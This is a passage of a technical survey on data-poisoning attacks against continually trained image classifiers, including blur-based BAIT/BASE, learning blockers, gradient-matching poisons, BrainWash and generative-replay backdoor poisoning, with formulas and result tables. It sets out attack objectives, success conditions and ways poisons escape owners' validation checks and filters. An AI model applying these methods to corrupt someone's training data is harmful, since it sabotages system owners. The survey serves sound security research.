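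An attacker who knows this little can't calculate which changes to an image would do the most damage, so Pawlak and colleagues used standard image corruptions such as blur, noise and changes of contrast, and kept the labels correct. Their BASE attack applies one corruption, usually Gaussian blur, to every image in the round. BAIT applies it to every image in half of the round's classes and leaves the other half clean.

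### How blur becomes a false cue

Suppose a round introduces cats and dogs, and the attacker blurs every cat. The network can then label the whole training batch correctly by checking whether each picture is blurred, without learning what either animal looks like. Lesort (2023), in *Spurious Features in Continual Learning*, calls such a cue a local spurious feature because it matches the labels within one task but not across all the data.

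Test images are sharp, so a network that relies on blur to recognize cats mistakes them for dogs. In class-incremental learning, it can also mistake trucks or frogs for dogs, because those images are sharp too. The errors Pawlak and colleagues recorded on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. At the end of training, the poisoned network almost never predicted the blurred class and far too often predicted the sharp class paired with it, including for images of other classes.

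BASE creates no such shortcut within the round. If every cat and dog is blurred, the network can't use the blur to tell them apart and has to learn their shapes from the blurred images.

### Joint and incremental training

Pawlak and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five rounds of two classes each, poisoned the third round and trained a ResNet-32 for 200 epochs per round. They compared LwF and EWC, neither of which stores old images, with joint training, which uses all the classes together. The table gives final accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five seeds.

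| Training | Attack | Earlier classes | Poisoned pair | Later classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | None | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Joint | BASE | 94.1% | 0.1% | 93.1% | 74.9% |
| Joint | BAIT | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| LwF | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| LwF | BASE | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| LwF | BAIT | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| EWC | None | 11.6% | 20.0% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
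| EWC | BASE | 15.0% | 4.2% | 29.5% | 18.6% |
| EWC | BAIT | 3.7% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 14.8% |

In joint training, BAIT halved accuracy on the poisoned pair and barely changed it on the other eight classes. With LwF, the same images lowered accuracy by 18.5 points on earlier classes and 13.7 on later ones, but by only 8.3 on the poisoned pair. Overall accuracy fell by 14.5 points, and almost 13 of those came from classes whose images the attacker did not poison.

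The difference probably arises because joint training includes sharp images of nine classes at once, so sharpness can't identify any one of them. In an incremental round without replay, the network trains on only two classes, and no images in the batch contradict the false cue.

The comparison reverses for BASE, which lowered overall accuracy by 18.2 points in joint training but only 2.7 with LwF. In joint training, blur separates the poisoned pair from the eight sharp classes, so the network learns to use blur to identify those two classes and recognises almost none of their sharp test images. Incremental training therefore makes some poison more harmful and some less. Even without an attack, however, LwF was about 33 points less accurate than joint training.

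### Weaker effects with EWC

With EWC, BASE slightly raised accuracy on both earlier and later classes. BAIT lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on earlier classes but did not lower it on later ones. EWC had little accuracy left to lose, which partly explains these results. Its clean run ended at 18.2% on a ten-class problem where guessing gives 10%, and it had almost completely forgotten the earlier classes. Immediately after the poisoned round, the clean run still classified 22.2% of the earlier classes' images correctly, compared with 6.3% for the run poisoned with BAIT.

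Low clean accuracy doesn't explain every small drop, though. On CIFAR-100, EWC's clean run reached 57.2% accuracy on the classes that arrived after the poisoned round, and BAIT lowered this by only 0.4 points, compared with 7.4 points for LwF on the same classes.

Distillation may account for the difference. LwF trains each new version of the network to match the previous version's outputs, so a false cue learned in one update can carry over to the next. Learning without Memorizing, a related method that also uses distillation, gave nearly the same results as LwF. On CIFAR-10, BAIT lowered its accuracy by 16.8 points on earlier classes and 12.6 on later ones. Pawlak and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and EWC differs from the other two methods in more ways than its lack of distillation.

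### Rounds with more classes

When the poisoned round contained more classes, BAIT did less damage and BASE did more. Pawlak and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, and poisoned the fourth round in both. CIFAR-100 had 50 classes in the first round and ten in each of five later rounds. Tiny ImageNet had 100 classes in the first round and 20 in each later round.

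| Dataset | Classes in poisoned round | Overall loss, BASE | Overall loss, BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2.7 points | 14.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 11.6 | 6.2 |

*Final accuracy lost with LwF. Each round counts equally, however many classes it contains.*

A plausible reason for BAIT's decline is that blur reveals less about the label when there are more classes. With two classes, blur is enough to identify the label, but with ten it only narrows the choice to five, so the network still has to learn shapes. Pawlak and colleagues attribute BASE's growing effect to the larger number of classes in the poisoned round and the greater overall difficulty of the problem.

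They also conclude that BAIT harms later classes more than BASE does. That was true on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100, later classes lost 7.4 points under BAIT but only 1.1 under BASE, which did most of its damage to earlier classes. But on Tiny ImageNet, BASE did more harm to both groups. Earlier classes lost 10.5 points under BASE and 5.5 under BAIT, while later classes lost 7.3 under BASE and 3.9 under BAIT.

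Spreading five corruptions across the poisoned classes of CIFAR-100, instead of one, reduced the overall loss from 9.7 to 8.3 points for BASE and from 8.9 to 5.6 for BAIT. But under BASE, the loss on the poisoned classes roughly doubled, from 16.2 to 33.0 points. Different corruptions on different classes probably act as cues to the class, which is the same shortcut that BAIT creates with one corruption.

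### How much of the round must be poisoned?

These attacks work only if the attacker controls most of the images in the affected classes. On CIFAR-100, BAIT was much less effective when it corrupted 80% of the images in half of the round's classes than when it corrupted all of them. The remaining sharp images presumably force the network to learn what the class looks like, since blur no longer identifies all its members.

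The strength of the corruption mattered less than the share of images corrupted. Fairly mild corruption lowered accuracy if the attacker corrupted at least 90% of the images in each affected class, but even the strongest corruption did little when the share was lower. At the lowest of five severity levels the effect was negligible, and Pawlak and colleagues compare such mild changes to ordinary data augmentation, in which owners deliberately vary training images.

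An attacker therefore can't reduce the damage gradually by poisoning fewer images. A provider who supplies a whole class could meet the requirement, but one who contributes a tenth of each class could not.

### Damage at the time and damage at the end

The accuracy gap between the clean and poisoned runs on the poisoned classes often looks smaller by the end of training, even though the poisoned network has not recovered. With LwF on CIFAR-10, the gap caused by BAIT on the poisoned pair shrank from 21.4 points immediately after the poisoned round to 8.3 at the end because the clean network forgot more. Its accuracy on the pair fell from 67.2% to 50.2%, while the poisoned network's fell from 45.8% to 41.9%.

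An early measurement can also show the opposite of the final effect. With EWC on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the poisoned pair after BAIT was 6.3 points higher than in the clean run at the end of the poisoned round, but 3.3 points lower by the end of training.

The owner's checks are even less informative. Validation images taken from the poisoned round carry the same blur as the training images, so the network can use the false cue to classify them correctly too. The owner also has no earlier result showing how accurate the network should be on classes it has never seen. Pawlak and colleagues propose a detector that measures changes inside the network instead of its accuracy.

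### Stability, plasticity and the spread of a false cue

The strength of LwF's penalty affects how much accuracy an attack removes from earlier and later classes. Pawlak and colleagues varied λ, the weight that LwF gives to matching the old network's outputs. At λ = 1, BAIT lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on earlier classes and 12.6 on later ones. At λ = 10, the losses were 7.1 and 7.4. They reason that a less plastic network learns less from the poisoned samples, and that one with frozen weights would learn nothing from them. Earlier classes probably lose more at λ = 10 because the stronger penalty preserves more of their accuracy in the clean run, so the attack has more to remove.

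Research on accidental bias seems to suggest the opposite. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) ran an experiment closely parallel to BAIT but without an attacker. They divided CIFAR-100 into rounds. In a biased round, they made most images in half of the classes greyscale and kept most images in the other half in colour. In the most biased version, 99% of the images in each class followed this pattern. They measured how often a correct prediction became wrong when they switched a test image between colour and greyscale.

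Lee and colleagues found that when the first of two rounds was biased, the network also relied on colour to classify the second round's classes, even though those classes had no such pattern in their training data. This effect generally grew the more the learner favoured stability. When the second round was biased, the network also came to rely on colour for the first round's classes, especially if the learner favoured plasticity. Stability therefore helped the false cue reach later classes in their experiments, whereas in the LwF experiment a stronger penalty protected them.

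The order of the rounds may explain much of this. In the forward test, the biased round came first, when the learner had no old knowledge to protect, so the network could learn the cue freely and a strong penalty then preserved it. The poisoned round in the LwF experiment came fourth, when the penalty also limited how much of the cue the network could learn. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023), an earlier version of the study, similarly reports that biased rounds in the middle of a sequence had little effect on the most stable learners. The two groups also measured different things, and reliance on colour can increase without any change in accuracy.

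Anyone who monitors only test error could miss a false cue that spreads to later classes. Lee and colleagues found similar accuracy on the second round's classes whether or not the first round had been biased, especially on CIFAR-100, even though the cue had spread. In a ten-round version of the experiment, the colour cue from the first round was still detectable after nine unbiased rounds. The cue also accumulated when several rounds contained the same bias. Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, similarly report that biased training data can make continual learners depend on shortcuts.

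### Poisoning the first round

On CIFAR-10 with LwF, BAIT harmed later learning by far the most when it poisoned the first round. A network that starts from random weights learns its basic visual features in that round, and Pawlak and colleagues found that a network trained on poisoned data from the start struggled to learn useful patterns afterwards. In the colour experiments, early bias also had a lasting effect.

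Poisoning of the first training set may be a less serious threat than it sounds, because the classifier's owner usually has more control over that set than over later ones. The owner can also start from a network that someone else has trained on clean data, but this protects the classifier only if that network is trustworthy.

### What replay changes

Retraining on stored images confined the damage to the poisoned classes. Pawlak and colleagues repeated the attacks on a network that kept 2,000 old images, a fifth of the size of a CIFAR-10 round, and mixed them into each new round. After BAIT, accuracy on earlier and later classes stayed within one percentage point of the clean run. Overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 71.3%, entirely because of lower accuracy on the two poisoned classes.

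Replay made BASE more damaging to the classes it targeted, as joint training had. Accuracy on the poisoned pair fell from 74.8% to zero. Overall accuracy fell to 64.6%, still higher than the 60.5% that LwF reached without any attack. The pattern was the same for GDumb, a method that trains a network from scratch using only a small, balanced store of examples.

The attacker in these experiments poisoned only one round, so all the stored images from earlier rounds were clean. Pawlak and colleagues call a guarantee of clean stored images unrealistic. An attacker who poisons several rounds could add corrupted images to the store, and the old images would then contradict the false cue less clearly. *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* reports that attackers can exploit the store even if they see only the classifier's predicted labels and have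 no data in common with its training set.

### Poison aimed at a class that has not arrived

BAIT harms later classes as a side effect, since the attacker doesn't know what they will be. Kluss and Bunzel studied attackers who choose a future class and try to stop the network from learning it, using manipulated data they call a learning blocker. They describe attacks on plasticity as a new subject, although Pawlak and colleagues had already measured harm to later classes.

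Kluss and Bunzel tested six attacks on three learners, iCaRL, DER and ER-ACE. iCaRL is a replay method. DER adds a new feature-extracting network in every round and freezes the old ones. ER-ACE also replays stored images, but calculates the loss on old and new images separately so that the newest class doesn't dominate. Each round introduced a single class from MNIST or CIFAR-10. They report 4,480 training runs, half of them without an attack.

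The two simplest attacks exchange labels or images, and neither requires access to the network. In label exchange, the attacker gives every image in one round the label of a class that will arrive later. For example, the round that should introduce the digit 2 contains 2s labelled "9", so when real 9s arrive, the network has already learned to label 2s as "9". In image exchange, the attacker keeps the labels but replaces the images, so the network first sees 9s labelled "2" and later sees 9s labelled "9".

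On MNIST, where Kluss and Bunzel tested only iCaRL, label exchange lowered accuracy on the later class for all 36 pairs of rounds. The drop reached 62 percentage points and did not vary consistently with the distance between the two rounds. Image exchange was most effective when the rounds were far apart. Accuracy on the victim class fell by 60 points when the poison was in the first round and the victim class was in the last, but by much less when the rounds were neighbouring.

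**Altering images by gradient.** The other four attacks make smaller changes, using projected gradient descent. The attacker trains a copy of the network, then repeatedly adjusts each image x by

x ← Proj(x − ε∇J / ‖∇J‖)

where J is the copy's loss for x when paired with a label from a different round, ε is the step size, and Proj pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original. In the attraction attacks, the attacker keeps the version with the lowest loss, which the network finds easiest to confuse with the other class. In the repulsion attacks, the attacker keeps the version with the highest loss. This is meant to push the two classes so far apart that learning the new one would require a large change in the weights, which the learner's protection against forgetting resists.

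Each type has two forms. The coincident form alters the victim class's own training images. The preceding form alters only the images in the round before and leaves the victim class's images clean. To prepare the preceding form, the attacker must train the copy on both rounds, and so needs the victim class's data before the owner uses it.

### Altering the class itself or the round before

The distinction between these forms is the most important one in the CIFAR-10 results, where the victim class always arrived one round after its paired class.

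| Attack | Images or labels altered | Accuracy on the victim class |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction, coincident | Victim class's own | Near zero for all three learners |
| Repulsion, coincident | Victim class's own | Near zero for all three, with one exception |
| Label exchange | Previous round | Lower for all three, by up to 40% for DER |
| Image exchange | Previous round | Lower in some rounds for ER-ACE and iCaRL, little changed for DER |
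| Attraction, preceding | Previous round | Unchanged for DER, mostly slightly lower for ER-ACE, higher in five of eight rounds for iCaRL |
| Repulsion, preceding | Previous round | Lower in four of eight rounds for DER, mostly unchanged for the others |

The coincident attacks were the most destructive, but they don't affect later classes. They lower accuracy on a class by corrupting its own training data, which is possible in any kind of training. The collapse in accuracy is still surprising, because on average the attacks altered fewer than half of the class's 5,000 images in a round, and Kluss and Bunzel don't explain it.

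Label exchange is the clearest evidence that poison can block a class that arrives later with clean data. It lowered accuracy for all three learners, except on one class for ER-ACE and iCaRL. Both use replay, which had limited the damage from blur. Replay may protect less here because the mislabelled images are stored under the victim's label and compete with the real ones when they arrive.

Image exchange was less effective at blocking the next class, but it increased forgetting for all three learners, by up to about 25%. The CIFAR-10 test may understate the attack's reach because it covered only neighbouring rounds, and on MNIST the attack was weakest in those rounds.

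The evidence for the preceding gradient attacks is weak. Some victim classes became harder to learn and others easier, and in one case ER-ACE's accuracy rose by more than 20%. Accuracy fell in four rounds out of eight, which is no more than would be expected by chance if the attack had no effect. The repulsion attack reduced accuracy on the next class by at most 10%, but by up to 70% on the class whose images it altered. The published formulas may partly explain this, because the repulsion attacks take the same step towards the other label as the attraction attacks and differ only in which version of the image the attacker keeps.

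The altered images may also be less subtle than the paper suggests. Kluss and Bunzel describe the changes as hard for people to notice, but allow each image to differ from the original by a total distance of 6. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical change of about 0.11 per value, more than three times the common limit of 8/255.

Kluss and Bunzel always presented the classes in the same order, so they can't separate the effect of a round's position from the effect of its class. For example, the large drop for poison in the first MNIST round and a victim class in the last involves only the digits 0 and 9.

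Both exchange attacks also replace an entire round of data, which would be hard to hide from an attentive owner. After label exchange, the batch that should introduce 2s contains no image labelled "2", so counting the labels would expose the attack. After image exchange, the counts are correct, but anyone who looked at a few pictures would see 9s labelled "2". Kluss and Bunzel leave to future work whether exchanging only a small part of a round would still block the later class.

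## How do optimised poisons make a classifier forget earlier classes?

Pawlak and colleagues used an unoptimised blur, and it still damaged old classes. Attackers who want to cause forgetting calculate their changes to the new images pixel by pixel, so that training on these images damages what the classifier already knows. Most experiments on such attacks date from 2022 and 2023, and no one seems to have published an independent replication in 2025 or 2026.

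### Pushing the weights against old classes

To first order, a training step changes the loss on old classes by −η h·g, where h is now the gradient on those classes and g is the gradient on the new batch. These gradients often oppose each other by chance, which is one way to describe ordinary forgetting. An attacker tries to make them oppose each other as strongly as possible.

The crudest method is to add images of earlier classes, with wrong labels, to the new batch. Suppose a classifier has learned digits and is now learning items of clothing. The attacker adds some 3s labelled "8", and each training step on them directly raises the loss on correctly labelled 3s. This works very well, but anyone who looked through the batch of clothing would notice the digits.

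In 2022, Li and Ditzler, in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks*, found a way to imitate this effect without old images or wrong labels in the batch. Their attacker looks for a small change δ to each new image such that

∇L(x_new + δ, y_new) ≈ ∇L(x_old, y_wrong)

The attacker alters a new image but keeps its correct label, so that its gradient resembles the gradient from an old image with a wrong label. If the two gradients matched perfectly, training on a shirt labelled "shirt" would change the weights exactly as training on a 3 labelled "8" does. The attacker adjusts the pixels over 240 small steps to increase the cosine similarity between the two gradients. No pixel may change by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

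### Why a penalty on weight change may not stop this

Regularisation-based learners are designed to prevent forgetting, but EWC's penalty, (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)², does not affect the first step of a new round. Every weight θᵢ still equals θᵢ* at that point, so the penalty's gradient is zero and the batch alone determines the direction of the step. The pull back towards the old weights grows only as the weights move away from them.

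If the batch keeps pushing weight i with a constant gradient gᵢ, the weight comes to rest at a distance of |gᵢ|/(λFᵢ) from its old value. Treating Fᵢ as the curvature of the old loss, that loss has then risen by about

½ Σᵢ gᵢ²/(λ²Fᵢ)

Doubling the EWC penalty strength λ cuts the damage to a quarter, but it also halves the distance that clean data can move the weights, because the penalty restricts useful and harmful updates alike. EWC also estimates the importance of each weight separately, so it can underestimate the damage when many weights change together.

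Hu and Duan derive a more general version for small changes δ to a batch. The weights shift by about (A + H)⁻¹Bδ, where A is the curvature of the loss on the new data, H is the penalty and B measures how strongly the gradient responds to changes in the data. The harm depends on how steeply the loss on all the tasks so far rises in the direction of that shift. To a good approximation, an attacker limited to a fixed amount of noise does the most harm by putting all of it in the single most harmful direction. Random noise of the same size is spread over thousands of directions, so little of it lies in that one.

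### Results from imitating mislabelled images

Li and Ditzler's attacker needs the learner's current weights, the new batch and images from the old task, but not the learner's importance estimates. In their first experiment, a small network learned the MNIST digits, then FashionMNIST, then KMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. They poisoned the second and third rounds of training and measured final accuracy on the digits.

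When optimised poisons made up 10% of each later batch, accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 56.3% for EWC and from 66.0% to 60.8% for synaptic intelligence (SI), a similar penalty-based learner. Accuracy on the other two datasets changed by less than three points. Adding the same share of mislabelled digits instead reduced accuracy on the digits to about 4–5%. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned the wrong answers. The optimised poisons therefore reproduce only a small part of the effect of mislabelled digits.

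In a second experiment, the five rounds contained the same digits at different rotations. EWC was the most robust learner, losing six points on the first rotation when poison made up 20% of the later batches. Li and Ditzler suggest that it benefits from keeping a separate importance estimate for each task. SI lost 14 points on the first rotation and eight on the second, so the attack also harmed a rotation it did not target.

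In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) extended the method to attackers who know less. They trained a substitute network on similar old images and used it to calculate the gradients. Between adjustments to the poison, they trained the substitute on it so that the poison would keep working as the victim's weights changed. The victim learned the targeted task first, and they poisoned only the last two of five training rounds.

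| Learner and dataset | Clean | Attacker knows the weights | Attacker knows neither weights nor design | Mislabelled old images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated MNIST | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Online EWC, rotated MNIST | 64.8 | 52.3 | 59.2 | 32.4 |
| SI, rotated MNIST | 54.5 | 42.4 | 47.0 | 21.4 |
| Generative replay, rotated MNIST | 93.3 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 16.5 |
| Generative replay, Split MNIST | 87.1 | 65.7 | 63.7 | 4.3 |
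| Generative replay, Split SVHN | 71.0 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 14.7 |

*Final accuracy on the first task with 5% poison in rounds 4 and 5*

Online EWC keeps one running importance estimate instead of one per task. In generative replay, a second network generates the old images.

Liu and Ditzler write that the attacker who knows the weights does the most damage, which was true on rotated MNIST. On the two split datasets in the table, the less informed attacker did slightly more damage, so keeping the weights secret gave little protection there. The attack was much weaker on CIFAR-10. With 3% poison, every version lowered accuracy on the first task by only two to three points, while mislabelled images lowered it by about six.

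Mislabelled images do far more harm than imitations, so an attacker would choose imitations only to avoid detection. In a test with the digits 0 and 1, Liu and Ditzler used a simple filter to remove the 5% of images furthest from their class average. The filter caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the imitations.

Hu and Duan cite another attack, by Han and colleagues in 2023, which also poisoned a new task's data to target one chosen earlier task. On variants of MNIST, it lowered accuracy on the earlier task for classifiers trained with EWC and SI.

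The tables in Li and Ditzler's and Liu and Ditzler's studies give accuracy only at the end of training. In Liu and Ditzler's study, the damage must have happened within the last two rounds, but neither study shows whether accuracy fell gradually or all at once.

### BrainWash: forgetting without the old data

Many incremental learners discard old images, and an outsider may never have seen them. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) removed the attacker's need for them. The attacker has the victim's current weights and the data for the next round, but does not know which method the learner uses to limit forgetting.

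The attacker first reconstructs rough substitutes for the old images from the network itself, a technique called model inversion. For each old class, the attacker adjusts an image's pixels until the network assigns it to that class with a low loss. Many meaningless patterns would also achieve this, so the attacker adds two terms to the loss to favour natural-looking images. One penalises very bright images and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Many networks store the averages and variances of their internal activity from training, and the other term penalises images that produce different values.

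Next, the attacker chooses noise δ for the new images by solving one optimisation problem inside another:

maximise L(reconstructed old images; θ̃), where θ̃ minimises L(new images + δ; θ)

The inner problem is to train the victim on the poisoned batch, and the outer problem is to find noise that makes the trained model bad at classifying old classes. Solving this exactly would require differentiating through the victim's entire training every time the noise changes, so Abbasi and colleagues simulate a single training step instead. To a first approximation, their attacker makes h·g as negative as possible, much as Li and Ditzler's does.

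The simulated step includes no penalty on weight change because the attacker does not know which penalty the victim uses. The attacker also can't predict the starting weights of the new output layer that the new round needs, so every simulation uses new random ones.

The "reckless" attacker solves the problem as written, regardless of whether the victim learns the new classes. The "cautious" attacker expects the owner to test those classes, so it subtracts a multiple of the loss on clean new images from the objective. In both versions, ε limits the change to each pixel value. Abbasi and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and 0.3, about three and ten times the common limit of 8/255.

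They tested five penalty-based learners with a ResNet-18 network. The training data arrived in rounds of ten classes, with ten rounds each for CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet (84-by-84-pixel photographs in 100 categories) and 20 for Tiny ImageNet. At test time, the classifier was given the round each image came from. The attacker poisoned every image in the last round. The first number in each cell below is the average fall in accuracy on earlier rounds since the classifier learned them, and the second is accuracy on the poisoned round's classes.

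| Dataset | Learner | Clean | Cautious, ε = 0.1 | Reckless, ε = 0.1 | Cautious, ε = 0.3 | Reckless, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | 5.2 / 68.3 | 9.5 / 58.8 | 12.6 / 51.0 | 24.7 / 42.2 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| | AFEC | 2.9 / 65.6 | 7.9 / 57.2 | 8.8 / 55.4 | 24.2 / 49.0 | 24.6 / 36.9 |
| | ANCL | 0.1 / 81.5 | 0.9 / 61.7 | 4.4 / 64.9 | 6.2 / 53.8 | 30.4 / 44.3 |
| | MAS | 1.8 / 62.6 | 5.8 / 61.4 | 6.4 / 53.7 | 22.8 / 50.7 | 17.9 / 45.0 |
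| | RWALK | 6.0 / 70.1 | 16.3 / 55.8 | 14.5 / 62.8 | 32.5 / 47.0 | 21.6 / 53.5 |
| miniImageNet | EWC | 3.9 / 56.8 | 15.0 / 42.5 | 23.1 / 28.3 | 27.9 / 32.2 | 34.4 / 22.5 |
| | AFEC | 1.3 / 53.3 | 14.7 / 39.7 | 22.6 / 30.9 | 27.6 / 22.8 | 38.2 / 13.2 |
| | ANCL | 1.8 / 74.5 | 6.7 / 34.8 | 5.3 / 29.5 | 14.6 / 38.0 | 14.1 / 21.4 |
| | MAS | 6.7 / 54.6 | 25.7 / 40.3 | 30.3 / 23.6 | 39.8 / 22.6 | 38.4 / 16.4 |
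| | RWALK | 5.6 / 66.3 | 13.5 / 45.9 | 17.9 / 38.0 | 21.4 / 37.4 | 27.4 / 22.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | EWC | 0.4 / 53.0 | 5.8 / 39.2 | 7.1 / 35.6 | 28.4 / 11.6 | 25.9 / 16.2 |
| | AFEC | 1.3 / 51.6 | 10.3 / 34.2 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 26.2 / 15.0 | 27.8 / 14.8 |
| | ANCL | 1.7 / 73.4 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 6.7 / 32.6 | 10.7 / 37.2 | 16.0 / 22.8 |
| | MAS | 1.1 / 59.4 | 5.0 / 54.2 | 12.9 / 31.2 | 25.5 / 37.8 | 28.0 / 22.6 |
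| | RWALK | 14.1 / 40.6 | 25.9 / 38.8 | 25.7 / 44.2 | 33.5 / 26.6 | 33.3 / 25.8 |

The clean and poisoned runs share the clean earlier rounds, so subtracting the clean run's forgetting from a poisoned run's gives the gap in their error on the old classes. This gap, which arose in a single round, averaged 10.7 points over the 15 rows for the reckless attacker at ε = 0.1 and 23.5 points at ε = 0.3.

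At ε = 0.1, random noise caused almost no extra forgetting, so nearly all of the poisons' damage came from the optimisation. At ε = 0.3, random noise alone produced an average gap of ten points, and for RWALK on CIFAR-100 it did more harm than the reckless attack. The results at ε = 0.1 are therefore better evidence that the method works, even though the damage is smaller.

The cautious attack is easier to notice than its name suggests, because at ε = 0.1 it lowered accuracy on the new classes by 14.7 points on average and on the old ones by only 7.6. An owner might still conclude that the new classes were simply hard to learn. In 9 of the 30 comparisons, the cautious attacker caused more forgetting than the reckless one, and the published table does not show how much results varied between runs.

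### What BrainWash depends on

Reconstructed images worked as well for the attacker as real ones. On CIFAR-100 with EWC, average forgetting was 28.8 points with the full reconstruction method and 28.2 with the actual old data. Reconstruction without the terms that make images look natural still produced 23.6 points of forgetting, compared with 5.2 in the clean run. Deleting old images therefore gives little protection against this attack if the attacker can get the model's weights.

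Strengthening EWC's penalty did not help much either. Abbasi and colleagues trained victims with a range of fixed values of λ, and the attack increased forgetting at all of them, including the value that worked best for the learner. Higher values reduced the damage slightly but made the network much worse at learning, a trade-off expected from the penalty's formula.

Forgetting also grew with the share of poisoned images in the last round and with the size of the noise. Abbasi and colleagues found that the attack still caused forgetting when they poisoned only a small share of that round.

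They also varied when the attack happened, using CIFAR-100 in 20 rounds of five classes. They poisoned the 10th, 15th or 20th round and measured forgetting straight afterwards. Forgetting was 17.5, 14.6 and 14.0 points respectively, compared with about two points or less without poison. These are three separate attacks, so they don't show damage building up.

Abbasi and colleagues attribute the decline to the poison's share of all the data so far, which fell from 10% to 5%. But a learner without replay never sees the earlier data again, and the per-batch poisoning rate was 100% each time. EWC's accumulated penalties may be a better explanation, since they make the weights harder to change with each round.

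### Poisoning memories that a network generates

An attacker can also make a classifier forget old classes by corrupting the data it uses to revisit them. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) designed poison that does no visible harm when it arrives but spoils the generated images that the learner uses later.

The attacker gives some images in the current batch a wrong label and adds a faint pattern to each. A small network produces a different pattern for every image. Because these patterns always accompany the wrong label, the classifier learns a backdoor, but it still labels ordinary images correctly. The attacker never needs to use the backdoor at test time.

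Meanwhile, the learner's generative model trains on the same batch. It learns which images go with which labels but largely fails to reproduce the patterns, because they depend on each image in too complicated a way. In the next round, it generates images of the old classes with wrong labels and no pattern. Without a pattern to associate with the wrong labels, the classifier learns them as general rules about the old classes.

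To stop one image's pattern from working on another, the attacker also adds some correctly labelled images that carry a pattern borrowed from a different image. In the main experiments, the attacker mislabelled 25% of each batch, put borrowed patterns on another 15%, and changed at most 5% of an image's pixels. The attacker could not see the victim's weights or its generated images, and used substitutes for both networks. But it had to alter the data in every round whose classes it wanted the victim to forget.

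On Split MNIST, accuracy on each pair of digits was close to 100% while the classifier was learning that pair, then fell to around 25%, with some fluctuation, once the next round began. In the clean run with replay, it stayed high. On CIFAR-10 split into five pairs, accuracy on past pairs fell to zero, as it did without replay. Because the drop is sudden and delayed by one round, an owner who tested each new class on clean images immediately after training on it would see nothing wrong, and would no longer have the original data by the time the drop appeared.

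The attack needs a lot of poison, at least when the substitute has the same design as the victim. With 15% mislabelled and 10% borrowed patterns, past accuracy on Split MNIST fell to about 30%, but with 5% of each it stayed above 70%. Yet in a test at that lowest rate with a substitute of a different design, past accuracy fell from 90% to 35%. Kang and colleagues present this as evidence that the attacker need not know the victim's design, but they don't explain why the less informed attacker did so much better.

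They tested the mechanism more directly. When 90% of the generator's training images carried the image-dependent patterns, only about 40% of its output did. A fixed white square appeared in almost the same share of the output as of the training images, and so did shapes in random colours and positions. The pattern therefore has to depend on the image, not just vary, for the generator to lose it. With a fixed square, the classifier would relearn the backdoor from the generated images and keep recognising ordinary images, so the attack would cause no forgetting.

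Simple label flipping fails because the classifier's owner would notice it immediately. When Kang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels without adding patterns, accuracy on the current digits was below 20% from the second round onwards.

### Poisoning a store of real images

The black-box attack in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* targets stored images instead of generated ones. The attacker can't query the victim classifier interactively, and trains a substitute network on ImageNet photographs that aren't in the victim's data. The attacker then uses five standard methods to find small changes that make the substitute misclassify an image, hoping that the changes will also mislead the victim.

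The victim models learned CIFAR-100 in ten rounds of ten classes each. For each learner, the table shows the average over 20 combinations of substitute network and method. "Replay" is plain retraining on stored images, and the other five learners add further protection against forgetting.

| Learner | Average forgetting | Altered images that fooled the learner | Accuracy began to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
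| Replay | 9.0 points | 49–58% | In early rounds |
| DER | 7.7 | 44–52% | In early rounds |
| MEMO | 7.0 | 30–52% | In early rounds |
| iCaRL | 2.7 | 48–62% | In later rounds |
| FOSTER | 0.8 | 47–55% | In later rounds |
| WA | −3.0 | 22–25% | In later rounds |

An image that fools a classifier isn't necessarily harmful to train on. The altered images fooled iCaRL at least as often as DER, yet iCaRL forgot much less. WA was both the hardest to fool and the only learner with negative average forgetting.

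The forgetting scores in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?* are hard to compare with those for BrainWash. The paper defines them as the mean difference between each task's initial and final accuracy, but it is unclear whether "initial" means before the attack or when the classifier first learned the task. The scores can be used to rank the learners but may not measure the error gap.

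The attacker lost little by not having the victim's data. With substitutes trained on CIFAR-100 itself, average forgetting was 7.8 points for Replay, 7.9 for DER and 5.7 for MEMO. According to the published analysis, unrelated data make the attack more effective, but the averages differ by less than 1.5 points for every learner, and DER forgot more when the substitutes were trained on CIFAR-100.

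This attack comes closest of all these to causing a gradual loss. Performance fell behind from the early rounds for Replay, DER and MEMO, but only later for iCaRL, FOSTER and WA. The learner may be retraining on more stored poison over successive rounds, but the experiments don't separate that effect from the difficulty of telling more classes apart.

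## Does a backdoor survive later clean updates?

A backdoor is something a classifier has learned, so an incrementally trained classifier can forget it. An attacker who can poison only one round therefore needs the attack success rate (ASR) to stay high while the owner continues training on clean data.

### Why clean data may leave a backdoor intact

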